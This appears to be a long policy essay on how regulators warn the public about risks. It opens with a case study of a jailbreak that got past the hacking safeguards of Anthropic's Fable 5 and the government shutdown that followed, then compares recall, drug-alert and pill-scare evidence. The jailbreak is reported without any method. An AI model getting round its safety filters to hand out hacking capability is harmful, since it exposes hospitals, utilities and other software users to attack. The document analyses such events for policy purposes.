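Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, which the company describes as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with filters that blocked risky questions about hacking and passed them to an older model.

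Within days, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past the filters. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon told Anthropic promptly. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. He did so that day, and added that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's leading models. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

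The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours that morning trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government rang at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, even inside the US. The company could not check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

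After two weeks of talks, Lutnick allowed Anthropic on 26 June to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" but kept the restrictions on Fable 5 (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that more than 100 companies and federal agencies were approved. The government lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases but also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

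### Was the danger real?

Both sides agreed that the Amazon researchers had got past a safeguard, but they disagreed about whether the method gave access to the unusual hacking ability that Anthropic had kept from the public.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the researchers got nothing from the model that other models could not provide. They had it identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. The paper reports that three less capable models identified the same vulnerabilities, and that at least eight models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit code. On the draft scale, this would be rated CJS-0, meaning no capability gain. Anthropic published the scale soon after the dispute, and that rating would have favoured the company, which is another reason for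 someone other than Anthropic to do the scoring.

Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and helped write the international standards for disclosing software flaws, read the research at Anthropic's request. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she concluded that it showed ordinary defensive work, which any capable model has to be able to do. Her opinion carries weight because she also sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and believed she was the only outside expert to have read the research. But Anthropic chose her, and she reviewed a report rather than testing the model. Dozens of other specialists signed an open letter asking the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They knew from daily use what comparable models could do, but Moussouris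 acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the research.

The government also had reasons to act. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and only the safeguards separated Fable 5 from Mythos 5. The company that gave the warning had at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic, so it had little financial reason to exaggerate. CNAS notes that, by Anthropic's own account, Britain's AISI had also developed a jailbreak for Fable 5 within hours. And officials could reverse a mistaken shutdown, but not a successful attack on a bank or a power grid.

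Officials also said they had tried a milder remedy first. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), White House adviser David Sacks wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official accused the company of "recklessness". A source close to Anthropic replied that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

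The government's case was weakest in its comparison with other models. CNAS reports that in April it took AISI only six hours to find a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The government took no action against that model. An official told Axios that other models did not surpass the bar set by Mythos. That is a coherent reason for treating Fable 5 differently, but only if the Fable 5 jailbreak gave people access to Mythos-level abilities. FOX Business reported that it had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities, while Anthropic said it had exposed none of the unique ones.

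The published evidence favours Anthropic on the specific results in the Amazon report. It does not fully settle what the method could have done, because the researchers used software with known or deliberately planted flaws, and weaker models could solve those problems too. To settle that, testers would have had to try the method on tasks only Mythos could complete. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account of the government's view. A pause of a day or two while CAISI ran the harder tests would have been easier to defend than an open-ended order.

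### What a public explanation would have changed

The government said very little on the record. It did not publish the order, the reason for it or its legal basis, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) noted at the time. The Commerce Department had probably used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs an export licence. The fullest account from a named person on the government's side was Sacks's post on X, which he said was what he believed to be true. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

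In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a congressional committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said CAISI makes such assessments and that no review by other departments had been necessary. His answer does not establish whether CAISI had evaluated the jailbreak or only the model's general abilities. Officials had little more than a day between Jassy's call and the letter, but running the reported tasks through a few rival models would probably have taken only an afternoon.

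A short public statement could have said that a trusted company had found a way past Fable 5's hacking safeguards, whether government testers had reproduced it, whether other models could do the same things, and what Anthropic had to do to get the controls lifted. None of this required describing the method. Secrecy would not have hidden the jailbreak's existence, since Anthropic announced it the same evening. Misusers could not have acted on the news while both models were offline.

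Because the shutdown had already removed whatever danger there was, the main value of such a statement would have been to open the government's reasoning to correction. Officials would have had to find out whether weaker models could do the same before signing it, and outside experts could have challenged a specific claim. Other developers would have learned what standard the government was applying. Instead, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the administration's request, with no published standard to follow.

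A stated reason would also have made the order look less like retaliation. Anthropic and the administration had been fighting for months over military use of Anthropic's models, and Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the controls were based on "objective national security concerns". An explanation might not have convinced him, but it would have given him evidence to examine.

If officials had rushed to announce on Friday night that Fable 5 gave the public the full capabilities of Mythos, they might have repeated Hamburg's mistake. They needed a way to tell people what they suspected without presenting it as a finding.

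### Listing a suspicion before confirming it

The FDA has such a method for medicines. Doctors, patients and manufacturers send it reports of harm that a drug may have caused, and reviewers look for patterns, called signals. A 2007 law requires the agency to publish a quarterly list of new safety information and potential signals of serious risk from these reports. The first list, in September 2008, named 20 drugs.

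Each entry gives the drug, the suspected problem and what the FDA is doing about it. The agency explains that listing a drug does not mean the FDA has concluded that the drug causes the harm, and that patients should not stop taking a drug because it is listed. Staff later update the entry to show, for example, that they have changed the drug's label or decided no action is needed.

Most of the suspicions that the FDA has resolved led to some action. Meera Dhodapkar and colleagues, writing in the *BMJ* in 2022, followed 603 signals that the agency had listed from 2008 to 2019. By the end of 2021 it had taken action on 322 of them, usually by changing the label, and closed 91 without action. The other 190 were still unresolved. The action rate suggests that the listed signals are more than rumours, but it does not prove that the drugs caused the harm in all 322 cases, since a regulator may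 add a precaution to a label while some doubt remains.

An AI regulator could keep a similar register. An entry for Fable 5 might have read: "Reported bypass of hacking safeguards; access suspended; comparison with other models under way." The regulator would update it within days, because quarterly updates would be far too slow for a hosted model. Closing an entry publicly would also clear a developer whose model proved no more dangerous than competing models.

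The comparison with medicines has one serious limit. While a way around a model's safeguards still works, even a cautious entry that names the model risks drawing the attention of people who would misuse it, and an entry about a drug's side effects rarely carries that risk. For a hosted model, the regulator should usually wait to add the name until the developer has blocked the method or suspended access. For an open-weight model, the regulator could first list the type of danger without naming the model, then add the name once it has confirmed the finding and alerted those who can defend against the danger.

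## Whether recipients can act: evidence from recalls

After confirming a danger, a regulator has to estimate how many people would protect themselves if it issued a warning. Product recalls provide some of the best data on this, because companies count the cars they repair and the toys they refund. US owners bring in about two-thirds of recalled vehicles, even though the manufacturer writes to them and the repair is free. The proportion is often much lower for products that nobody has to register.

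### How a warning loses people

A warning protects someone only if it reaches them, they understand it, they believe it applies to them, they can act on it, and they do. Some people drop out at each step, so the losses compound.

Suppose a regulator warns that criminals are using a voice-cloning tool to imitate relatives, and advises families to agree on a password. The warning reaches 60% of the people at risk. Of those, 80% understand it, and 70% of the people who understand it think they could be targeted. Of that group, 90% have relatives they could agree on a password with, and 60% of those do so. Although each step loses no more than 40% of the people who reach it, only about 18% of the people at risk end up protected (0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.6).

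With the same invented numbers, the protected share would rise to 27% if the regulator reached 90% of people instead of 60%. It would rise only to 23% if the regulator instead rewrote the notice so that every reader understood it. If recipients had nothing feasible to do, the share would be zero however many people read the notice.

### What car owners do

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees US vehicle recalls, publishes completion rates, meaning the share of affected vehicles that owners have had repaired. Its *2025 Annual Report Safety Recalls* (2026) gives an average of 67.0% for recalls issued in 2023 and 73.4% for those issued in 2024. The 2024 average may be too high because some slow recalls from late that year may be missing. The agency includes a recall only after five quarters of reports, unless it has already reached 100% completion. Since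 2014 the yearly average has stayed between 61% and 74%.

Recall completion rates are much lower for older vehicles. For recalls issued from 2018 to 2022, NHTSA found a completion rate of 84.1% where the oldest vehicle covered was no more than three years old, and 34.2% where it was ten or older. Owners of new cars still visit the dealer for servicing, and the manufacturer usually has their address, whereas older cars have often changed hands.

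NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) shows that owners drop out at every step of a recall. Much of its evidence comes from the recall of Takata air bags, which could explode and throw metal fragments into the car. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices. Many who did receive them thought the air bag might only fail to inflate, or that a seat belt would keep them safe. Others suspected the notices were a scam or a sales pitch. In a 2018 survey, 40% of owners said inconvenience was their main reason for not getting the repair.

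Manufacturers eventually repaired almost 80% of the Takata vehicles, according to *Vehicle Safety* (2024), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. They contacted owners at least monthly, in several languages, and offered towing, loan cars and repairs at the owner's home. They also had organizations that owners trusted more contact them. NHTSA reports that recall letters from state motor vehicle departments produced two to three times the repair rate of manufacturers' notices alone. When Virginia's toll operator emailed about 37,000 account holders, the repair rate was eight to ten times higher than with other outreach.

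These multiples come from pilot projects, most of which had no randomly chosen comparison group, and the initial repair rates can be low. A campaign that raises monthly repairs from 1% of the remaining cars to 4% is a 300% increase, but it still leaves 96% of those cars unrepaired that month. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to suggest that a regulator should consider who delivers a warning as well as what it says. A small water company may pay more attention to the firm that maintains its pumps than to an AI agency it has never dealt with.

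The evidence on blunt language is less clear. The independent monitor of the Takata recalls concluded that words such as "kill" and "explode" do more to make owners act than "defective" does, and owners who were interviewed recommended labels such as "urgent recall". But when NHTSA built a statistical model from 3,297 recalls, the best predictors of completion were the age of the oldest vehicle, the manufacturer and the wait for a remedy. A mention of death, fire or injury in the official description of the risk was not among the final predictors. The monitor could still be right, because the model used that description rather than the wording of every letter, and NHTSA had no good measure of defect severity. But the results do suggest that stronger wording is a poor substitute for an available repair.

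About 67% of recalled vehicles get fixed when the manufacturer can offer the repair within 60 days, but only about 45% when owners have to wait a year. Recalls with long delays may differ in other ways, such as needing scarcer parts, so the delay may not account for the whole gap. A regulator that warns about an AI system before people can act on the warning may have a similar problem, since people who find no useful instruction in the first notice may ignore the second.

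Recall completion rates are highest when owners have to do very little. NHTSA officials told GAO that recalls fixed by software updates sent directly to the car have very high completion rates. Similarly, a new filter on a hosted model takes effect without users having to install anything.

### Toys, appliances and food

Recall figures for other consumer goods vary widely, partly because they count different things. CPSC's *Recall Effectiveness Workshop Report* (2018) gives an overall correction rate of 65% across 865 cases the agency closed in fiscal years 2014 to 2016. That rate includes goods still in warehouses and shops, which companies can retrieve without consumers having to act. In a separate study of 32 recalls, CPSC found that about 25% of the consumers thought to be using a recalled product had contacted the company.

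Advocacy groups report even lower figures. In *New KID reports show urgent improvements needed* (2024), the safety group Kids In Danger says that companies successfully recalled only 22% of the affected children's products that consumers already had. For its study, *Recall Reality* (2024), the group requested records on 96 recalls from 2022 but obtained enough data on only 34, so the figure may not represent the rest. Public Interest Network's *Too Much to Recall* (2024), which campaigns for easier refunds, cites an estimate that consumers return or discard 6% to 10% of recalled products.

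Correction rates probably understate the effect of a recall notice, because some people respond in ways the company cannot count. A parent may throw away a cheap toy without claiming a refund, and CPSC notes that people may keep a product and use it more carefully. Even so, the gap between the correction rates for children's products (22%) and vehicles (73%) is wide. NHTSA sees a similar gap within its own recalls, where child seats, tyres and other equipment have lower rates than cars. It attributes the gap mainly to state registration, which makes car owners easier to find. An AI developer can likewise message every account holder of a hosted model, but has no list of the people who downloaded an open-weight one.

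Many people who think food recalls are important don't act on them. William Hallman and colleagues at Rutgers University interviewed a random sample of 1,101 American adults by telephone in August and September 2008. More than 90% considered recalls essential to protecting public health, the researchers wrote ten years later in Food Safety Magazine, and more than 80% said they paid attention to news reports about them. But only about 60% had ever looked for a recalled food at home, according to *Consumer responses to food recalls* (Hallman, Cuite and Hooker, 2009). Many believed that recalls mattered mainly to other people. Nearly 40% were interested in government email alerts, but only 6% had signed up for them.

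Some people also responded in the wrong way. Only 10% said they had ever found a recalled product, but more than a quarter had thrown food away after hearing about a recall. So at least one in seven had discarded food without ever finding a product they knew to be affected. More than one in ten had eaten something they thought had been recalled. These are people's own recollections from 2008, and some may have found no recalled product because they had never bought one. The results are still a reason for regulators to check whether readers of a warning can tell which product it covers. AI users may find this hard, because the same model can run under different names in a bank's help page, a homework app and a search engine.

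### Who could act on an AI warning

The table applies the same test to AI by asking what each audience could do within a week of a specific, accurate warning.

| Audience | What they could do within a week | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | Disconnect an unsafe AI assistant from their email and bank accounts, or switch to another product | Loss of a useful tool; no protection from what other people do with it |
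| Likely fraud victims | Agree on a family password; confirm any request for money through a known number | A few minutes, and an occasional delay to a genuine request |
| Software maintainers | Fix the flaws the AI system can find, and release an update | Overtime, postponed work and the risk of breaking something |
| Hospitals and utilities | Install urgent updates, disconnect equipment from the internet, test backups and manual controls | Staff time, interrupted services and sometimes postponed treatment |
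| DNA synthesis firms, which make genetic material to order | Screen orders more strictly and hold suspicious ones for review | Delays for legitimate laboratories, and extra staff |
| The developer | Block the dangerous use, suspend abusive accounts and search its logs; for an open-weight model, withdraw the official download and alert known business users | Refusals of harmless requests and lost revenue |

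How much a partial response helps depends on the danger. If a third of families adopt a password, criminals who clone voices can no longer easily fool those families. Each hospital that secures its network likewise protects its own patients. But if nine out of ten DNA synthesis firms tighten their screening, someone seeking a dangerous sequence can order it from the tenth. A 90% completion rate, which would be high for a car recall, might achieve little here unless the remaining firm also acted or could not make the sequence.

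Ordinary users who stop using a chatbot that can help plan attacks don't directly protect anyone. If a large number of them cancelled their subscriptions, the developer might fix the problem sooner, but a regulator can usually just ask the developer for a fix.

### When the fix causes the failure

The people best placed to act on a warning may also lose the most by doing so. A run of technology failures in November 2026 showed that even a sensible response to a real danger can interrupt the services it is meant to protect.

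In October, an alert about serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs websites around the world, led organisations to update their systems urgently. AI had helped find the flaws. On 17 November, an internal network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified communications went offline. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, told Fox News that patching after the PHP alert had caused some systems to "not come back up". *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reports that the wider PHP work also caused some limited outages and delays. On the day the NSA network failed, US cyber authorities were also urging organisations to patch a new flaw in Java, another widely used language.

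The NSA said only that its network had gone down during "scheduled routine maintenance". Installing patches is maintenance, so this is compatible with Clayton's explanation but does not confirm it. The evidence for other outages that month is weaker. Stanciuc (2026), in *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*, reports that banks also linked failures to hurried patching. JPMorgan Chase publicly blamed a software bug that affected its internal hardware. Microsoft traced its outage partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not responsible. The government said there was no sign that the outages were connected, so it would be wrong to blame them all on flaws found by AI.

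Former security officials have nevertheless warned that pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase downtime, DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*. An engineer who has a night to install an update, rather than a month, may have to install it everywhere without first testing it on spare equipment.

Waiting to install a security patch is also risky, because publishing the patch can increase the danger to systems that don't have it. Google reported in November that attackers are using AI to work backwards from a patch to the flaw it repairs, then attacking systems without the patch. Justin Cappos, who teaches cybersecurity at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

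Operators can reduce both risks by updating in stages. Suppose a hospital group has 5,000 computers and an update disables one in 50 of them. If the group installs it everywhere overnight, it will lose about 100 machines. If it starts with 100 computers, it will very likely notice the fault after losing about two. It might still immediately update the machines connected to the internet, because attackers can reach those most easily.

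A regulator can help by stating which versions are vulnerable, whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, and whether a temporary measure will work while engineers test the patch. An instruction to update everything immediately is easier to write, but it forces an emergency response on operators who may have no affected equipment. For each specialist audience, the regulator should compare the harm a fast response would prevent with the harm it might cause, especially in hospitals, where an outage can injure people just as an attack can.

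### Which dangers the public can act on

Members of the public can act when the danger reaches them directly and a simple precaution reduces it. Impersonation fraud is the clearest case. If warned that an AI assistant leaks private files or follows instructions hidden in emails, they can disconnect it. If an AI system has made phones or home routers easier to break into, they can install an update once the manufacturer releases one.

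Households can do very little about an AI system that helps someone make a pathogen, attack an electricity grid or break into a hospital's computers. DNA synthesis firms, grid operators, software maintainers and the developer are the ones who can take useful precautions, and most of them need technical information that a household would not understand.

The public might have a role if an attack seemed imminent. In the water example, residents could store a few days' drinking water, as they do before a hurricane. But forecasters can predict roughly when a hurricane will arrive, while a laboratory that has found a dangerous capability usually cannot say whether, where or when anyone will use it. Residents cannot keep preparing indefinitely for an attack on an unknown date. Until the regulator has evidence of a plot, the water company can do far more with the finding than its customers can.

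## What drug safety alerts did to use and health

Recall figures measure how many people respond to a warning, but with drug safety alerts we can also measure the effects on health, because health services record prescriptions, hospital admissions and deaths. The average alert cuts use of a drug by only a few per cent. A few alerts have had much larger effects, some of them harmful. After a 1995 British warning about blood clots from the contraceptive pill, some women stopped taking it and thousands became pregnant. Slow warnings have also done damage. American regulators took two years to get a heart warning onto the label of the painkiller Vioxx, which may have caused tens of thousands of cases of heart disease while it was on sale.

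### Which alerts changed prescribing

In 2012 Stacie Dusetzina, then at Harvard Medical School, and colleagues reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about 16 drugs or types of drug. Doctors' responses depended on what the FDA asked them to do. When it advised against a drug for one group of patients, use usually fell in that group and often in others. Warnings against prescribing two drugs together typically took more than a year, or several repeats, to have much effect. Requests for extra tests or check-ups produced only small, temporary increases in monitoring but generally reduced use of the drug, according to Newswise's *Regulatory Advisories Show 'Varied and Unpredictable Impact'* (2012). It seems many doctors found it easier to avoid a drug than to monitor the people taking it.

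*Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, 2011) reported that doctors were more likely to change what they prescribed to new patients than to alter existing treatment. They also stopped prescribing a drug faster if there was an alternative. Specific and repeated messages worked better, but most doctors and patients did not know exactly what the FDA had recommended.

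In *Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (2020), Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues measured the effects of British alerts on a common scale by comparing prescribing a year after each alert with the level predicted from the earlier trend.

| British alerts | Average change in prescribing after a year |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the drug from sale | −78% |
| Restriction or change in what the drug should be used for | −34% |
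| "Be aware" message with no recommended action | −11% |
| All alerts sent by direct letter to health professionals | −47% |
| All alerts published in a drug bulletin | −13% |

Letters also did better than bulletins when the researchers looked only at restrictions (42% against 17%). Regulators tend to save letters for the most urgent dangers, which may explain part of the gap.

These averages are probably too high for a typical alert. Most of the studies covered just four types of drug, and researchers are more likely to study and publish dramatic cases. Morrow, Mintzes and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Influence of drug safety advisories on drug utilisation* by selecting alerts from four countries according to fixed rules. They compared prescribing after each alert with prescribing in a country or period that had no alert. Across 20 alerts that did not concern doses, prescriptions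 fell by an average of 5.8%. Only five of the 20 produced a fall of more than 10%.

An American warning that linked the diabetes drug pioglitazone to bladder cancer preceded a 29% drop in its use. A British warning about breast cancer in men taking finasteride, a prostate drug, made no measurable difference. When the FDA recommended lower doses of the sleeping pill zolpidem in 2013, doctors switched to weaker tablets but prescribed more of them, so the total amount dispensed rose by about 18%.

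Warnings about more serious dangers do not reliably get a stronger response. De Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, examined 31 safety letters sent to European health professionals. Fewer than a third of the 103 outcomes they assessed showed a strong effect, and letters about deadlier risks were no more effective than the rest. Clear instructions may help more. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares two warnings about giving antipsychotic drugs to people with dementia in Scotland. The evidence of an effect was much stronger for the 2004 warning than for the 2009 one, which the researchers attributed to how the two were written and sent. Morrow's team found that alerts with prescribing advice had a larger effect than those without it, but the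 difference could have been due to chance.

Far fewer researchers have checked whether alerts made people healthier. Goedecke (2018) found that only 27% of 153 studies measured health outcomes, and that few examined unintended effects of the alert, such as patients switching to another drug. Weatherburn and colleagues could re-analyse only seven health outcomes. On average, the harms the alerts were meant to prevent fell by 10%, while other harms rose by 7%. We can't tell from these percentages whether the alerts did more good than harm, because a 7% rise in a common condition can outweigh a 10% fall in a rare one.

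### The pill alert of October 1995

On 19 October 1995, Britain's Committee on Safety of Medicines warned that "third-generation" contraceptive pills, which contain the hormones gestodene or desogestrel, carried about twice the risk of a blood clot in a vein as older pills. Such clots can kill if they reach the lungs. The Independent reported that officials advised the roughly 1.5 million women on seven popular brands to switch, and told them to see a doctor before stopping.

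Readers can't work out how many extra cases "twice the risk" means without knowing the original risk. The rate of extra cases is the original rate multiplied by one less than the relative risk. Official estimates at the time were about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women on older pills and 30 per 100,000 on the newer ones, a difference of about 15 clots a year per 100,000 women.

15 × (2 − 1) = 15 extra clots a year per 100,000 women

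That is one extra clot for every 6,700 women. If all 1.5 million women had changed to older pills, they would have avoided about 225 clots a year. About one or two clots in a hundred are fatal, so the change would have prevented two to five deaths a year. Pregnancy carries a higher risk than either type of pill, about 60 clots per 100,000 women.

The committee made its announcement before journals had published the research behind it. *Social consequences. The 'pill scare'* (Mansour and Szarewski, 1999) reports that many doctors did not receive their official letter until after the news had broken, so worried patients were calling surgeries that had no information to give them.

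Most women did roughly what the committee wanted. The Guttmacher Institute, a reproductive health research group, reported that third-generation pills fell from 63% of pill use before the alert to 18% afterwards in one large database of patients. Martin, Hilton and Kerry found in *The impact of the October 1995 'pill scare' on oral contraceptive use* that the number of women prescribed any pill was only 3.5% lower six months later. Official statisticians thought one user in twenty might have given up the pill because of the warning, which would be more than 100,000 of Britain's two to three million pill users.

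Abortions in England and Wales rose from 163,638 in 1995 to 177,495 in 1996, the first increase since 1990. Cooper (1997), in *Health*, reported that the rate among teenagers rose by nearly 16%. The alert may not explain all of the increase, since the annual total kept rising for two more years.

Del Bono, Francesconi and Best (2011), in *Health information and health outcomes*, estimated the effect more carefully by comparing the change in conceptions after October 1995 with the usual seasonal change in other years. In the five months after the alert, conceptions rose by about 7%, abortions by 9% and births by 6–7%. They found no similar rise after October 1996 or October 1997. England and Wales had about 800,000 recorded conceptions a year, so this implies roughly 25,000 extra pregnancies in five months, of which about 6,000 ended in abortion.

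The effect was strongest among women under 25 and those with less money. Births rose by 10% among women outside the labour force, but there was no clear change among professionals and managers.

The evidence now supports the committee on the link with clots, although Del Bono and colleagues wrote that later research had disproved it. In a 2000 study, Hershel Jick and colleagues found that third-generation pills carried about twice the clot risk of older ones. Pill users in their database had 35 clots in the four years from 1996, nine fewer than expected if women had kept taking the same types of pill. An earlier analysis of the same database had found no change, but it compared the types of pill less precisely. Large studies in Denmark and Britain have since confirmed the higher risk.

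So the alert was accurate, and it prevented some clots. If about 70% of the 1.5 million women changed from the newer pills to older ones, as the database suggests, they avoided roughly 160 clots a year. The extra pregnancies would have caused only about 15 clots, but the pregnancies themselves were the larger harm. Weighing 25,000 pregnancies, some of which the women came to welcome, against 160 clots requires deciding how much each matters. The committee could have foreseen the pregnancies, because earlier pill scares had ended in the same way, as The Independent's *The risks of telling all* pointed out in 1996.

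A similar scare in France had a better outcome. After heavy press coverage of clots in late 2012, use of third- and fourth-generation pills fell by 45% within a year, and many women changed to older pills, implants or intrauterine devices. Hospital admissions for clots in the lungs fell by 11% (341 admissions) among women of child-bearing age, but not among men of the same age or older women, according to the journal Prescrire. French abortions also rose by almost 5% in 2013. The state began paying their full cost that year, which may account for some of the increase.

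### The boxed warning on antidepressants

In 2004, the FDA combined the results of 24 trials of antidepressants in more than 4,400 children and teenagers. About 4% of those taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% of those taking a placebo. No one in the trials died by suicide. That October, the agency ordered a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, and told doctors to watch young patients closely. In 2007 it extended the warning to people under 25 and added that depression itself raises the risk of suicide, as Scientific American's *Risks and Benefits Collide in Expanded Suicide Warning for Antidepressants* reported.

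Doctors then diagnosed less depression as well as prescribing fewer drugs. Anne Libby and colleagues found in insurance records that diagnoses among children rose from about 3 to 5 per 1,000 between 1999 and 2004, then fell back to the 1999 level after the FDA began issuing warnings. It is more likely that families stopped seeking help, or that doctors avoided a diagnosis they no longer felt comfortable treating, than that so many children suddenly recovered.

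The best-known study of what happened next, published by Christine Lu and colleagues in the *BMJ* in 2014, covered about 7.5 million people in 11 American health plans. By the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use was 31% below the earlier trend among adolescents, 24% below it among young adults, and 14.5% below it among adults aged 30 to 64, to whom the warnings did not apply. Poisonings with psychiatric drugs, which the researchers used as a sign of suicide attempts, were 22% above the trend among adolescents and 34% above it among young adults. These increases amounted to about two extra poisonings per 100,000 adolescents and four per 100,000 young adults. The number of suicides did not change noticeably in any age group.

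Critics objected to using poisonings with psychiatric drugs as a measure of suicide attempts, because people who overdose often take painkillers, which the measure leaves out, and some of the poisonings it counts are accidents. Catherine Barber and colleagues found no rise in suicide attempts in national hospital data or surveys of school students. Lu's team had used poisonings because hospital records often don't state whether an injury was deliberate, but that problem doesn't make poisonings an accurate measure.

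The other objection is that these studies extend the earlier trend and count any departure from it as a possible effect of the warning. Suppose poisonings had been falling by one per 100,000 people each year and had reached 16 per 100,000. The model would predict a rate of 14 two years later. If the rate stayed at 16, the researchers would report a 14% increase relative to that prediction, even though poisonings had not become more common. They might be right if the rate would have kept falling without the warning, but nobody can observe whether it would have.

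In 2024, Stephen Soumerai and colleagues published a review of this research in *Health Affairs*. They found 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. They concluded that the warnings had reduced depression care without bringing the closer monitoring the FDA wanted, and that poisonings and suicides among young people had risen. Roger McIntyre, a Toronto psychiatrist who was not involved, told MDedge that the results were a reason to "pause, rethink, and possibly recalibrate" the warning.

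The review is less independent than it looks, because Soumerai and Lu had worked on some of the studies in it. One of these estimated that the warnings may have contributed to nearly 6,000 additional suicides by 2010, but the estimate assumes that a decline in suicides that began in the 1990s would otherwise have continued. The US also went through a financial crisis and an opioid epidemic in those years, which may have contributed to the suicides. According to Regulation (2026), the libertarian Cato Institute's magazine, the FDA's decision "appears to have increased" youth suicide, but this evidence cannot support that claim.

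There is strong evidence that treatment fell, including among people the warning did not cover. A rise in overdoses is plausible, but a rise in suicides remains unproven. There is also no good evidence that the warning saved lives. Dawson and Pies (2026) conclude in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that antidepressants protect adults overall and do not increase completed suicides among young people. If they are right, keeping young people off the drugs would not have prevented suicides.

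The FDA softened the text by deleting a statement that antidepressants had been shown to cause suicidal behaviour in children, as The Pink Sheet's *Revised Antidepressant Labeling Drops Language On Suicide Causality* reported. The boxed warning was still in force in 2026, although the agency does remove warnings that later evidence contradicts. In January 2026, it removed a warning about suicidal thoughts from weight-loss drugs.

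By contrast, on 15 October 2026 Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA (2026), announced that antidepressant leaflets will carry a boxed warning about suicidal thoughts, and that it expects a safety card in or on each pack. It said that "the aim is not to discourage use" and urged patients not to stop without speaking to a health professional. British women received similar advice about the contraceptive pill in 1995, and some stopped taking it anyway. The MHRA would be wise to track diagnoses and prescriptions from the first month, so that it can respond if people start avoiding treatment.

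### Vioxx and the cost of waiting

The case of the painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib) is the best argument against saying nothing until the evidence is complete, as a regulator might be inclined to do after the pill and antidepressant cases. Merck began selling the drug in 1999 for arthritis and other pain, and promoted it as gentler on the stomach than older drugs.

In March 2000, Merck received the results of a trial that compared Vioxx with an older painkiller, naproxen, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx halved serious stomach problems, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, compared with four taking naproxen. The published article left out three of the 20. Merck attributed the difference to naproxen protecting the heart rather than Vioxx damaging it. To account for the whole difference, naproxen would have had to prevent 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

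FDA advisers discussed the results in February 2001, but the label did not change until April 2002. Until 2007, the agency had no power to order a company to change a drug's label, so it had to negotiate. The new label described the heart attacks under "precautions", without a boxed warning, and worldwide sales in 2003 were still about $2.5 billion. The FDA had put the trial data on its website for the 2001 meeting, but patients rarely read advisory committee briefing papers. The agency could have publicised its concerns much more widely without Merck's consent.

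On 30 September 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx after another trial found that patients taking it had 1.50 heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 100 patient-years, compared with 0.78 for patients taking a placebo. Because this trial compared Vioxx with a placebo rather than naproxen, naproxen could not explain the difference.

Estimates of the harm Vioxx caused vary widely. David Graham, a safety officer at the FDA, and colleagues calculated that the drug had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the US. Graham had earlier estimated that it led to about 28,000 more heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths through 2003 than if patients had taken the rival drug Celebrex. The results depend on the comparison drug, the doses people took and how much risk they already faced.

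An earlier warning would have prevented only some of these cases. If 60,000 of them occurred after the summer of 2000, a warning then that cut use by 11%, the British average for a "be aware" message, might have prevented about 6,600. A restriction that cut use by 34% might have prevented about 20,000. Some patients would have had more stomach bleeding on older painkillers, but doctors could reduce that risk with another medicine.

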